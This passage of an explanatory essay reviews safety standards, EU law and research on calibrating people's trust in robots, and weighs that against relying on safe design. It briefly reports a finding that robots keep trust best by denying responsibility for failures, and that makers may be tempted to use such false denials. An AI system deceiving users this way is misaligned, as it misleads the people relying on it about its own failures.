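Manufacturers work under older and stricter rules. ISO 12100, the general standard for machine design, sets out three steps for reducing risk, and the European Union's machinery law requires the same order:

1. Remove the hazard or reduce the risk through the design itself.
2. Add guards or protective devices against the risk that remains.
3. Tell users about the risk that is still left, and about any training they need.

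For the tea robot, the first step might be a lidded cup or cooler tea, the second a sensor that keeps the gripper closed until the woman has a firm hold, and the third a warning to keep her other hand clear. The maker can't skip to the warning just because it's cheaper.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies this order to moving parts. Makers must design them to prevent dangerous contact, and fit guards or protective devices where a risk persists. Guards must not be easy to bypass. Emergency stops must back up the other safeguards and may not replace them, so the maker of a robot arm can't justify leaving out a guard by providing a stop button, which would help only a user who was watching.

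The user's trust matters most at the third step. A warning protects her only if it changes what she believes or does, and someone who has taken 200 cups without a spill may give it little attention.

### Foreseeable misuse

An assessment can also cover misplaced trust from the start, under the duty to consider foreseeable misuse. According to Certifico's annotated edition of the Machinery Regulation, people must be able to operate, adjust and maintain a machine without risk under the foreseen conditions, and the design must account for any reasonably foreseeable misuse. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2021)202* (2021), part of the original proposal for the Regulation, kept ISO's idea of readily predictable human behaviour but used the instructions for use as the standard for misuse.

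ISO 12100's examples of reasonably foreseeable misuse include lapses of concentration, carelessness, taking the easiest way to do a job, and children's behaviour. The standard does not mention overtrust, but a person who trusts a robot too much is likely to do several of these things. NHTSA also used the concept of foreseeable misuse in its investigation of Autopilot.

The duty can change the result of a risk assessment considerably. In the earlier example of a robot that spills one cup in 200, watchful users suffered 1 scald per 1,000 cups and inattentive users suffered 4.5. A maker who assumed that everyone would watch the gripper would underestimate inattentive users' scalds by more than three-quarters. If 1 scald per 1,000 cups is tolerable and 4.5 is not, the maker has to change the robot, even if nobody has measured users' trust.

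A maker also can't escape the duty by adding instructions. If the manual tells the woman to watch the gripper and she looks at the television, that is easily foreseeable misuse. If the manual doesn't mention watching, she is using the robot as intended, and the maker has to make that safe too.

However, this duty under machinery law does not require makers to find out what users believe. They can rely on experience with similar machines, or assume that nobody pays attention. Assuming the worst is often cautious enough, but it works only for misuse that the maker has thought of. Wagner and colleagues found that most parents they asked expected their child to run, jump or climb in a children's exoskeleton. A designer might allow for inattentive parents without guessing this. A survey of users' expectations would help makers discover foreseeable misuse.

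### ISO's standards for robots

ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, applies these general principles to factory arms. Its 2025 edition requires measurements of contact force, safety functions with a stated reliability, information for users, and a risk assessment that covers foreseeable misuse. It contains no test of what users believe about the robot after reading the information. This omission may do little harm when the user is a trained worker whose employer controls the site.

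Trust calibration matters especially for ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, because their users may have no training and no supervisor. The 2014 edition addresses some hazards that depend on what people know, such as someone being unaware of a robot because it moves quietly. But it does not test whether people know what the robot can do. Someone may see a robot bringing tea and still be wrong about when it will let go of the cup. The revision that ISO put to a vote in 2024 extends the standard to more kinds of robot, which would make such a test more useful, but it does not necessarily include one.

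Humanoids raise a problem that the older standards were not written to address. The Machinery Regulation requires that machines be stable enough not to fall over, and that a power failure not lead to a hazardous situation or cause a moving part to fall. A robot that can stand only while its motors keep it balanced will have difficulty meeting both requirements.

ISO is therefore writing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1. According to ZDNet Korea, Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade body, told a humanoid conference in early 2026 that experts had struggled to agree on how to define a humanoid, because the machines vary in their number of arms and legs and some have wheels. The committee instead chose to cover every industrial mobile robot that must keep balancing and may fall if it loses power, including four-legged ones. ISO approved the project in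 May 2025. More than 120 experts from 17 countries have joined, and they aim to publish the standard in about May 2028.

Until then, nobody can say whether ISO 25785-1 will deal with users' trust. Franklin described the hazard of falling, which the committee could address by requiring people to keep a minimum distance, whatever they believe about the robot. The standard will also cover only industrial robots, and the committee is scoping it to avoid overlap with ISO 13482. A humanoid sold for home use would presumably have to meet ISO 13482 or its successor.

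ISO standards are voluntary, but Franklin pointed out that a company has little choice about following one once its customers or regulators demand certification. If a future standard included a test of users' trust, many robot makers would probably have to run it, even if no law required it.

### A British guide to ethical hazards

BS 8611 comes closer than any other standard to recommending such a test. It is a British guide to the ethical design of robots, first published in 2016 and revised in 2023. As in a safety assessment, designers list the ways a robot could cause ethical harm, estimate the risk of each, and reduce it. The hazards include loss of trust, deception (intended or not), and people's tendency to treat robots as if they were human. For some of these, the guide recommends validation with users.

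A maker who followed this advice for the tea robot might ask a group of older people what they thought it could do, and discover that its friendly face led them to expect a gentler grip than it had. BS 8611 does not specify how large the group should be, how to score the answers or what result would be good enough, so two companies could follow it and produce results that can't be compared. It is also only a guide, so a maker can ignore it and still sell the robot.

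### The Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027. It replaces a 2006 directive, and there is no transition period, according to Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026). Unlike BS 8611, it binds anyone who wants to sell a machine in the EU.

The Regulation addresses perceived safety and intelligibility, but it does not require makers to test users' trust, so they need not find out whether people overestimate a robot. Makers must adapt their protection against dangerous contact and psychological stress to people who share a space with a machine or interact with it. Where relevant, machines that work with some autonomy and whose behaviour can evolve must also communicate to operators, in a way they can understand, what they are about to do and why.

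Gowling WLG also describes new rules for machine learning. An independent body must assess any machine that uses it for a safety function, such as detecting people, before the machine goes on sale. A machine that continues to learn must stay within defined limits. These rules should help keep a robot's abilities in line with what its users have learned to expect, but they apply only to the robot's behaviour.

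### Over-reliance in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws that mentions over-reliance. Under Article 14, the maker of a high-risk AI system must supply it so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, interrupt it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much.

Article 14 sets requirements for design and information. The maker doesn't have to show that overseers' trust matches what the system can do, and an overseer who understands automation bias in general might still overestimate the robot she is supervising. The provision also protects only some of the people at risk. A nurse who supervises a lifting robot would benefit from it directly, but the patient being lifted and a visitor nearby have no role in overseeing the robot. Article 14 refers in particular to systems that give information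 or recommendations for people's decisions, which describes a medication reminder better than a robot arm.

It is also unclear how makers will demonstrate compliance. The EU presumes that a system complies if it follows a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write for this purpose and the EU officially publishes. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that these bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. The others were still in development, so makers had no official method for checking whether overseers stay aware of over-reliance.

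Article 14 will not apply directly to most robots. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where the requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly. Cars and aircraft were already in that part. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the chapter of the AI Act that contains Article 14, so some provision on over-reliance should apply to factory and household robots. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation by a French body concerned with workplace risks, notes that the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Until then, makers can choose to follow the AI Act's harmonised standards.

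KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work, describes the amendment as arriving at short notice and long remaining contentious. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that the change leaves makers for two years without AI-specific rules equivalent to those in the AI Act. The article gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose automatic emergency braking fails to recognise a worker who steps out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes just in time but has no way to find out why the system failed. A driver who overtrusted the system might not have been watching, and so could not have braked in time.

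The criticism is partly right, because the Machinery Regulation has rules on machine learning but none yet on over-reliance. However, the Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's own requirements for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. Even if machinery had stayed under those requirements, Article 14 would have applied to the forklift no earlier than the Commission's new rules should. The larger danger is that the Commission will be late or will write a weaker provision.

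Surgical robots are treated differently because they are medical devices, which the Omnibus did not move. AI systems in them that count as high-risk must therefore meet Article 14 itself from August 2028. Hospitals may still buy robots that don't meet it after that date, because a maker that has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model under the old rules as long as the design doesn't change significantly.

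The AI Act also has a more general rule that organisations supplying or using AI systems must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The Omnibus added that these organisations do not have to guarantee any specific level of understanding. A hospital could meet this obligation by running a course on its surgical robot, without checking whether the surgeons accurately understand what it can do.

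None of these documents requires a robot to pass a test of its users' trust:

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Closest provision | Test of users' trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 12100, all machinery | In use, under revision | Foreseeable misuse | Omits |
| ISO 10218, industrial robots | 2025 edition | Foreseeable misuse, information for users | Omits |
| ISO 13482, personal care robots | 2014 edition, revision drafted | People unaware of the robot | Omits |
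| ISO 25785-1, balancing industrial robots | Planned for about May 2028 | Not yet published | Not yet known |
| BS 8611, ethical design | Voluntary guide | Loss of trust, deception | Recommends validation with users, sets no pass mark |
| Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Foreseeable misuse, stress, communication of planned actions | Omits |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Applies to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028 | Awareness of over-reliance | Omits |

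### Current practice

Sárosi reviewed 121 studies of humanoid robots from 2021 to 2025 and found that safety researchers still focus mostly on physical risk. Recent work on physical safety covers collision avoidance, joints that yield, and control systems that handle faults and falls. Researchers less often covered ethical and social questions, which included users' trust, perceived safety and data protection.

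The review may exaggerate the imbalance somewhat because it covers safety engineering, and a psychologist who studied how far people trust a humanoid robot might not call the work safety research. But this separation is also part of the problem, because an engineer who searched the safety literature for advice on trust would find little.

In *The Trust-Safety Divide* (2025), Salehi Fathabadi complains that specialists in formal verification have little contact with researchers who study trust. The specialists prove mathematically that a system can't break certain rules under stated conditions, but their proofs mean little to a hospital manager or a railway operator. The trust researchers understand how trust forms but lack the rigour needed for safety-critical machines. In one of the paper's examples, engineers prove that an automatic train control system will never cause a collision under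 specified track conditions. But the operators can't tell why it makes its decisions, so they distrust it and override it, which makes the trains less safe.

The complaint about separate research fields is convincing and fits what Sárosi found, but the evidence that the divide keeps good robots out of use is weaker. Salehi Fathabadi cites surveys in which only 44 per cent of people felt comfortable with businesses using AI, and 91 per cent of organisations doubted that they were ready to use it safely. These figures concern AI in general, and people's discomfort may be justified. The paper also wrongly claims that the AI Act requires high-risk systems to demonstrate social acceptability.

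Salehi Fathabadi wants verification to cover trust as well as safety, and calls on ISO and other standards bodies to write standards for this. Under a suggested formula, a robot's action is trustworthy if the user could understand an explanation of it, if it is predictable for the task, and if it is safe in the circumstances. Engineers could perhaps verify all three conditions before anyone used the robot. But a robot could meet them while its user wrongly believed that it could also do something else. A worker might, for example, trust a lifting arm to stop for him when it can't. The paper does list the formal treatment of trust calibration as an open question. A standard based on the formula alone would cover the robot's trustworthiness but not whether users' expectations of it were accurate.

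## Whether users' trust can be calibrated, and the case for relying on design instead

A test of users' trust would be of little use if makers could not help users pass it. Researchers have tried several ways to match people's trust to what a robot can do. However, many of their experiments show only that a method raises or lowers trust, and a user whose trust rises may already have trusted the robot too much.

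### Telling users how a robot fails

The most direct way to calibrate users' trust is to tell them how often the robot fails, and how. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, tested this online with real results from published robotics research. They analysed responses from 101 people, who each judged 16 household tasks, such as moving a bottle of tea to the refrigerator. Before each task, participants saw up to four pieces of information: the robot's estimated success rate, its most likely failure, and the same two facts about a similar task. The researchers then showed them a video of the robot succeeding or failing, picked at random according to its real success rate.

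Participants felt more comfortable having the robot do the task in their home when its success rate was higher. Descriptions of likely failures did not make them more comfortable, although most participants called the descriptions useful. Only the estimated success rate made people significantly better at predicting whether the robot would succeed, and even with it they were right only 61.9 per cent of the time. Someone who always predicted success would have done slightly better, because the robots succeeded about 66 per cent of the time on average.

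The researchers inferred these predictions from how confident people said they were, and counted neutral answers as predictions of failure, so the figure may understate how much participants understood. But when people expressed the highest confidence, the robot's estimated success rate averaged only about 76 per cent. The estimates were also unusually accurate, because they were the robots' test results.

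In a follow-up, 14 people watched a real robot put soup cans on a shelf. One of them wanted to know whether a failure would damage anything or hurt anyone. A success rate gives the chance of failure but not the harm a failure would cause.

*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) proposes showing users the situations in which the robot's choice of action matters most, and what it would do in each. If one of these situations arises later, the user can let the robot continue. If she considers a situation critical but the robot never treated it that way, she should take over at once. For example, a demonstration might show that the tea robot takes special care near the edge of a table but not when a child is under its arm. The woman would then know when to step in, provided she remembered the demonstration and recognised the danger in time.

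A robot can also fail on purpose to show its partner what it can't do. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes a robot that does this early in a task. Its software compares the benefit of revealing a limit with the benefit of doing the best it can, given what the partner knows so far. A tea robot could drop an empty plastic cup to show that it may drop things, but it could hardly scald its user to show that it may cause burns.

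There is little evidence that telling users about a system's limitations calibrates their trust. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (Jelínek and Fischer, 2023), a small humanoid robot played charades with people who could win or lose a chocolate. The robot always tried to build trust first, then described its limitations, turned against its partner, and finally apologised. Turning against the partner lowered trust and the apology raised it again, but Jelínek and Fischer report no clear effect from describing the limitations. Technical problems left only 14 usable participants, so the study could easily have missed an effect. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* reports a similar result for AI without a robot body. People's trust fell as they worked through 15 examples, but exposing the system's limitations did not by itself explain the change.

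### Displaying uncertainty and giving reasons

A robot could instead show its confidence at each moment, so that people know when to be careful. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) tested this with pedestrians and an automated car that could display its confidence as a percentage. People trusted the car more when it displayed its confidence explicitly, and more when its confidence was high. Both effects were large, with partial eta squared values (the share of variation an effect accounts for once the other effects are set aside) of 0.36 and 0.31. But the study found no interaction between the two, so it gives no sign that the explicit display made trust follow the car's confidence more closely.

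In interviews, 12 participants said they would trust a car more if it communicated its uncertainty, and eight said they would trust it less. One participant liked seeing that the car had detected a pedestrian, but questioned what the car was doing when it showed a confidence of 20 per cent. Such doubt is useful if it makes a pedestrian wait at the kerb.

A user who fully believes a display will also believe its errors. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that AI agents' statements of confidence can mislead users, and suggests investigating whether reliability figures from tests would calibrate trust better. Warning people about a bad display can backfire. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), most people who received help noticed that an AI system was overconfident or underconfident, but they lost trust in its predictions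 as well as its confidence scores, and used it too little.

Reasons can persuade people without making them better judges. In Nayyar and colleagues' simulated evacuation, a robot took people to a meeting room by a roundabout route, then pointed to one exit while a crowd ran towards another. The researchers varied what the robot told people in the emergency:

| Robot's message | Participants who followed it |
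|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| An invitation to follow | 22% |
| An invitation, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| An invitation, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| An invitation, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

Each group had about 60 people, and the group that saw no message came from an earlier study. The increases for the plain invitation and for "because I am a robot" were not statistically significant. The claim about the closest exit clearly worked, but both exits were equally far away, so it was not a good reason to choose the robot's. A faulty robot could make the same claim. A longer explanation did not persuade more people, and it delayed them by about seven seconds. Wang and colleagues likewise saw that people tended to overtrust the healthcare robot whether or not it explained itself.

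### Movements and requests for help

When a robot can't do something, it often just stops, and people learn very little from that. *Expressing Robot Incapability* (Kwon, Huang and Dragan, 2018) presents a method for generating movements that show what the robot is attempting and why it can't succeed. The method searches the movements the robot can physically make for the one most similar to a successful movement. If a cup is too heavy, for example, the arm might strain upwards without lifting it. People understood both the goal and the obstacle, and became more willing to work with the robot.

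That willingness doesn't measure calibration, but a movement of this kind at least gives people accurate information about a specific limit. The method works only if the robot can detect that it is about to fail. If a sensor wrongly registers the woman's grip and the gripper opens early, the robot detects no failure and so doesn't make the movement.

Some robots ask for help when they are unsure. In *Peek into the ‘White-Box’* (2025), a field study of a robot in a public place, ten participants said that being involved when the robot was unsure made them trust it more, while six reported no significant change. Some took it as a sign that people were still in control, and two felt safer around the robot. People may reasonably prefer a robot that asks to one that guesses. The request can also prevent an accident without changing anyone's trust, since the robot waits for an answer. But a strong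 robot that asks a passer-by for help may draw that person within its reach.

### Prompts and attention monitoring

Other systems intervene when a person's reliance looks wrong. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021) compares the user's estimate of the robot's reliability with its actual reliability. The robot gives a cue to lower the estimate if it is too high and tries to repair trust if it is too low. The paper cites work by Okamura and Yamada in which spoken prompts were more effective than other sounds or visual signals. The robot needs both values to choose a response, and neither is easy to measure.

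The best recent evidence for prompts comes from people taking advice from an AI system. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that forcing people to pause before accepting the system's advice reduced over-reliance when their trust was high. When trust was low, a message that the AI was thinking did not reduce under-reliance. A pause could suit a robot arm, which can hold a cup for two seconds before letting go, but it would not suit a car at motorway speed.

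A robot that monitors its user's attention does not need to estimate the user's trust. Wagner, Borenstein and Howard recommend in Communications of the ACM that some robots recognise whether a user is distracted, is a child or has an impairment that raises the risk. They also suggest that a car warn its driver before a difficult manoeuvre, such as a left turn across traffic. These proposals have not been tested in a trial, and the crashes in Ford's hands-free cars show that a monitor can miss a distracted driver.

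Even a monitor that works may regain the driver's attention too late. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) cites a 2009 study by Merat and Jamson in which drivers using automation responded to critical events much later than those driving manually, despite an audible request to take over. Monitoring is therefore more useful if it stops the driver's attention from lapsing, and better still if the robot can refuse to act without that attention. A tea robot that keeps its grip until the woman looks at the cup gives her some protection even if she thinks it never spills.

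### Supervised first sessions

Pagliarani and colleagues propose "capability onboarding", in which new users experience the robot's limits in a structured session before using it alone. They point out that drivers of partly automated cars now learn what the car can't do by watching it fail in the first few drives. A technician could instead use cold water to show the woman how the tea robot handles a thick rug, an overfilled mug and a cup that she grips only lightly.

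The proposal sounds sensible, especially for failures that are common and easy to stage, but nobody has yet shown that such sessions prevent injuries. They would also miss visitors and children, and might do little about the inattention that develops over months of uneventful use.

### What experience can't teach

Suppose a robot fails with the same probability p each time, independently of what happened before. The chance of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still consistent with such a run at 95 per cent confidence, set this chance to 5 per cent:

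(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For all but small values of n, the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the woman drinks five cups of tea a day, her own experience can tell her this much:

| Cups without a spill | Time taken | Spill rate she still can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 days | 1 in 7 |
| 300 | 2 months | 1 in 100 |
| 1,825 | 1 year | about 1 in 600 |
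| 30,000 | about 16 years | 1 in 10,000 |

If watching is worthwhile whenever the robot spills more than one cup in 1,000, she would need 3,000 faultless cups, or about 20 months, before her experience alone justified looking away. People tend to be convinced much sooner. In Violette and colleagues' betting experiment, after only two successes, 62 per cent of those who had first seen an uncorrected failure gave the robot's past successes as their reason for betting on it. One wrote that the earlier error "has been resolved". Their bets were sensible, since they needed only even odds, but two successes can't rule out that the robot fails three times in four.

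A user may have other evidence, such as the maker's test results. A thousand tea robots serving five cups a day would deliver 30,000 cups in six days, so a maker could quickly learn about failures that no single customer would notice. Telling customers the result would help only if they understood the difference between one spill in 200 and one in 2,000. Sheidlower and colleagues' participants responded to success rates as intended, but those rates averaged about 66 per cent, and a difference between two very rare failures may be harder to appreciate.

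Experience can also mislead people about how serious a failure can be. Suppose the robot spills one cup in 200 and one spill in 100 causes a serious burn. At five cups a day, the woman can expect a serious burn about once in 11 years. By then she will probably have seen around 100 spills, nearly all minor. Even if her estimate of the spill rate is exactly right, she may have concluded that the worst outcome is a wet sleeve.

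Software updates can make even accurate knowledge of a robot obsolete. In an invented example, a robot serves equal numbers of ceramic mugs and plastic cups. It spills one mug in 100 and one cup in 1,000, so the woman learns to watch the mugs and ignore the cups. An update then changes the rates to one mug in 1,000 and one cup in 200. As before, she avoids 80 per cent of scalds when she watches and 10 per cent when she doesn't.

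| Per 1,000 drinks | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Spills | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Scalds | 1.45 | 2.35 |

The update prevents nearly half the spills but increases scalds by about 60 per cent, because the woman is still watching the wrong cups. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues that developers should keep updates compatible with what users have learned about a system's reliability. That would mean rejecting this update, or at least telling her about the plastic cups. According to *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), people have trouble adjusting their trust after an update unless someone makes the differences obvious, and they tend to assume that a system always improves after feedback.

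### The case for safe design

These difficulties strengthen the more basic objection that a robot should be safe whatever its user believes. This objection follows from the order of protective measures in machinery law.

A safety engineer could argue that a person's beliefs are the least dependable part of the system. A maker who relies on the woman to watch the gripper is relying on attention that may be good in the morning, worse in the evening and almost absent during the news. Engineers would reject a sensor that unreliable. A lid protects her with every cup, and it also protects her grandson, a guest who has never seen the robot, and a person with dementia who can't remember yesterday's demonstration. No first session would have reached the people who died in the other vehicles in the Ford crashes.

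The engineer might also worry that makers would use the results of a trust test to shift attention from the gripper to the user. If the robot scalds the woman, its maker can argue that she knew the risk if she passed the test, or that she misused the robot if she failed. The worry is plausible, since Tesla is blaming the driver in its Florida appeal. In Tempe, investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of a death, although Uber had removed several protections that didn't depend on her.

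Testing users also costs money that a maker could spend on the robot. If a lid costs less than a study with 100 older people and prevents nearly all the scalds, it would make no sense to run the study first.

This objection seems right for hazards that a maker can remove at reasonable cost. The replies to it concern the remaining hazards and who should be responsible for them.

### Replies to the objection

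Some useful robots can't currently be made safe by design alone. Humanoids, for example, collapse if an emergency stop cuts their power. According to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* (September 2026), engineers therefore try to bring a humanoid to a neutral position first, such as standing with its arms at its sides. Even that may be dangerous if people are close by, the floor is slippery or the robot is holding something.

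The institute's researchers worked with Siemens to find, through simulations, the situations in which a humanoid can stop safely. Their system, PRISM, alerts an operator when the robot may not be able to stop safely. This improves the design, but it also shows that a person's beliefs still matter. Someone used to factory robots may trust the red stop button completely and press it while standing next to the humanoid. If she knows the robot might fall, she can step back first.

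An engineer who favors relying on design could answer that nobody should sell a robot for use around people until it can stop safely. That answer is convincing for a robot that dances at parties, but harder to accept for one that helps someone out of bed, if the alternative is waiting a long time for a nurse or trying to get up alone.

Another reply is that people disable safeguards they misjudge. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that people may turn off systems that raise too many false alarms. In a study it cites of a system that automatically steers aircraft away from the ground, one pilot said a single mistake would probably lead pilots to switch it off. Such a system can save lives only when it is on, so its effectiveness depends partly on what its users think of it.

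This reply is weaker than it looks, because the pilots may be judging an annoying system accurately. The remedy for false alarms is again better design, so that there are fewer of them. Better information helps when a guard works correctly but the user doesn't see why it acts as it does. For example, a worker may think a robot arm stops absurdly early when he is still a metre away, and be tempted to bypass the sensor. He might leave the sensor alone if he knew that most of that distance allows for how far he can walk while the arm is stopping.

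The most important reply is that regulators can make the maker, rather than the user, responsible for calibrating trust. Pagliarani and colleagues call matching users' expectations to a robot's demonstrated abilities a core responsibility of design, though they do not propose making it a legal duty. If regulators did so, a maker would have to show that typical customers understand the robot's main limits after seeing its advertising, instructions and behaviour. If 40 out of 100 customers wrongly believed that the robot's arm would stop for a child, the product would fail and the maker would have to change it.

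Regulators could also limit the shifting of blame by requiring the robot to meet its injury limit even when users are inattentive. Accurate trust would then prevent some of the remaining injuries, but makers could not use it to excuse a missing safeguard. A court might still hold a user's knowledge against her after an accident, so the rule would work best if the law also barred makers from using a good test result as a defence.

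### Friendly faces and polished videos

Makers have a commercial reason to do badly on such a test, because people buy robots they trust. Pagliarani and colleagues say that home robots now arrive with expressive faces, soft surfaces and carefully selected demonstration videos, which build trust before buyers have seen what the robot can do. They call this trust "borrowed, not earned". Films and stories have taught people to associate large eyes with kindness and an armoured humanoid shape with competence. The researchers cite evidence that exposure to fictional robots raises people's expectations of real ones, and that cuteness makes robot faces seem more trustworthy. They also cite a caregiving study in which one brief encounter with a soft gripper significantly increased people's trust in robots.

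A selected video is especially weak evidence. If a robot succeeds in one attempt out of five, a maker who films ten attempts has an 89 per cent chance of getting at least one success to publish, and viewers won't see the failures. An experiment by Violette and colleagues suggests how persuasive such videos could be. Participants watched short videos of a robot arm without being told that a person was controlling it remotely. After the last two successes, every group's average confidence in the robot was higher than before the first video, even in the groups that had first seen it fail.

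An apology can have a similar effect after a failure. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, 30 people worked with a four-legged robot that delivered foam bricks and counted stock. When it failed, it displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. This restored 44 per cent of the lost trust in the delivery task and 38 per cent in the counting task. People's ratings of its competence recovered only partly, and most of the recovery concerned interaction and communication. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that people can forgive a robot and still take its failure into account.

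Mangalindan and colleagues found that denying responsibility was the best way for a robot to keep the trust of people who already trusted it. They advise designers not to use false denials, but a maker who measured success by customers' trust would have an incentive to ignore this advice. In these experiments, methods that raise or restore trust generally have clearer effects than methods meant to match trust to capability. A company could therefore describe its work as trust research while making its customers' trust less well calibrated.

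Wagner, Borenstein and Howard suggest avoiding features that encourage people to treat robots as human, at least in some cases. But a robot that looks like factory equipment may frighten off a person it could help. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend an appearance that fits the robot's real role and abilities. They also want standard signals for what a robot can and can't do, which people could learn once, like traffic signals, and recognise on any robot.

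Honest advertising may sometimes benefit a company. Pagliarani and colleagues cite evidence that people who start with low expectations are less disappointed by a robot and judge it more favourably. But a company that advertises modestly still has to compete with one that shows its robot folding laundry perfectly. A rule for all companies, such as requiring every demonstration video to state how many attempts the robot needed and whether a person controlled it, would reduce the honest company's disadvantage.

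### Which tasks need which approach

The two sides disagree less about specific tasks. Safety should depend mainly on design if the maker can remove the hazard cheaply, if a failure would happen too fast for anyone to respond, or if the people at risk can't be expected to understand the robot. Calibrating users' trust matters more if the robot's usefulness depends on a person deciding when to rely on it.

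| Task | What design can do | What the user can do | Main need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving hot drinks | Remove most of the danger with a lid or cooler tea | Watch the gripper | Design |
| Working beside a factory arm | Limit its speed and force | Keep out of its way, if there is time | Design |
| Lifting a patient | Reduce the chance of a fall | Decide beforehand whether to accept the lift | Design, with accurate information before the lift |
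| Walking among people as a humanoid | Reduce the chance and force of a fall | Keep a distance | Both |
| Leading people out of a fire | Make the directions more reliable | Choose another exit | Calibration |
| Doing unfamiliar chores at home | Limit force and block some dangerous actions | Choose which chores to give it | Both |
| Driving under supervision | Brake automatically and check the driver's attention | Watch the road and take over | Both |

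The strongest case for calibrating users' trust is a robot that guides people out of a fire. Lids and padding cannot protect someone whom the robot sends to a blocked exit, and people who ignore correct directions may also die. Makers can improve the directions, but each visitor still has to decide whether to follow them. Few visitors will have used the robot before, so a first session to calibrate their trust is impractical, and they have to judge how far to trust the robot within seconds.

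Unfamiliar household chores are a less dramatic case. Sheidlower and colleagues studied robots that use general-purpose AI models, which owners will ask to do things that nobody has tested. A maker can limit the arm's force in advance, but can't list every fragile object, staircase and pet in every home. An owner who knows that the robot handles glass badly can at least keep it away from glass objects.

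Supervised driving is the hardest case in which to choose between calibrating trust and relying on design. A driver who understands the car's limits and keeps watching can prevent a crash that the car would otherwise cause, so calibration is worth pursuing. But pedestrians can't control how closely the driver watches, and may not know that the car is driving itself, so its emergency braking has to work even when the driver has stopped paying attention.
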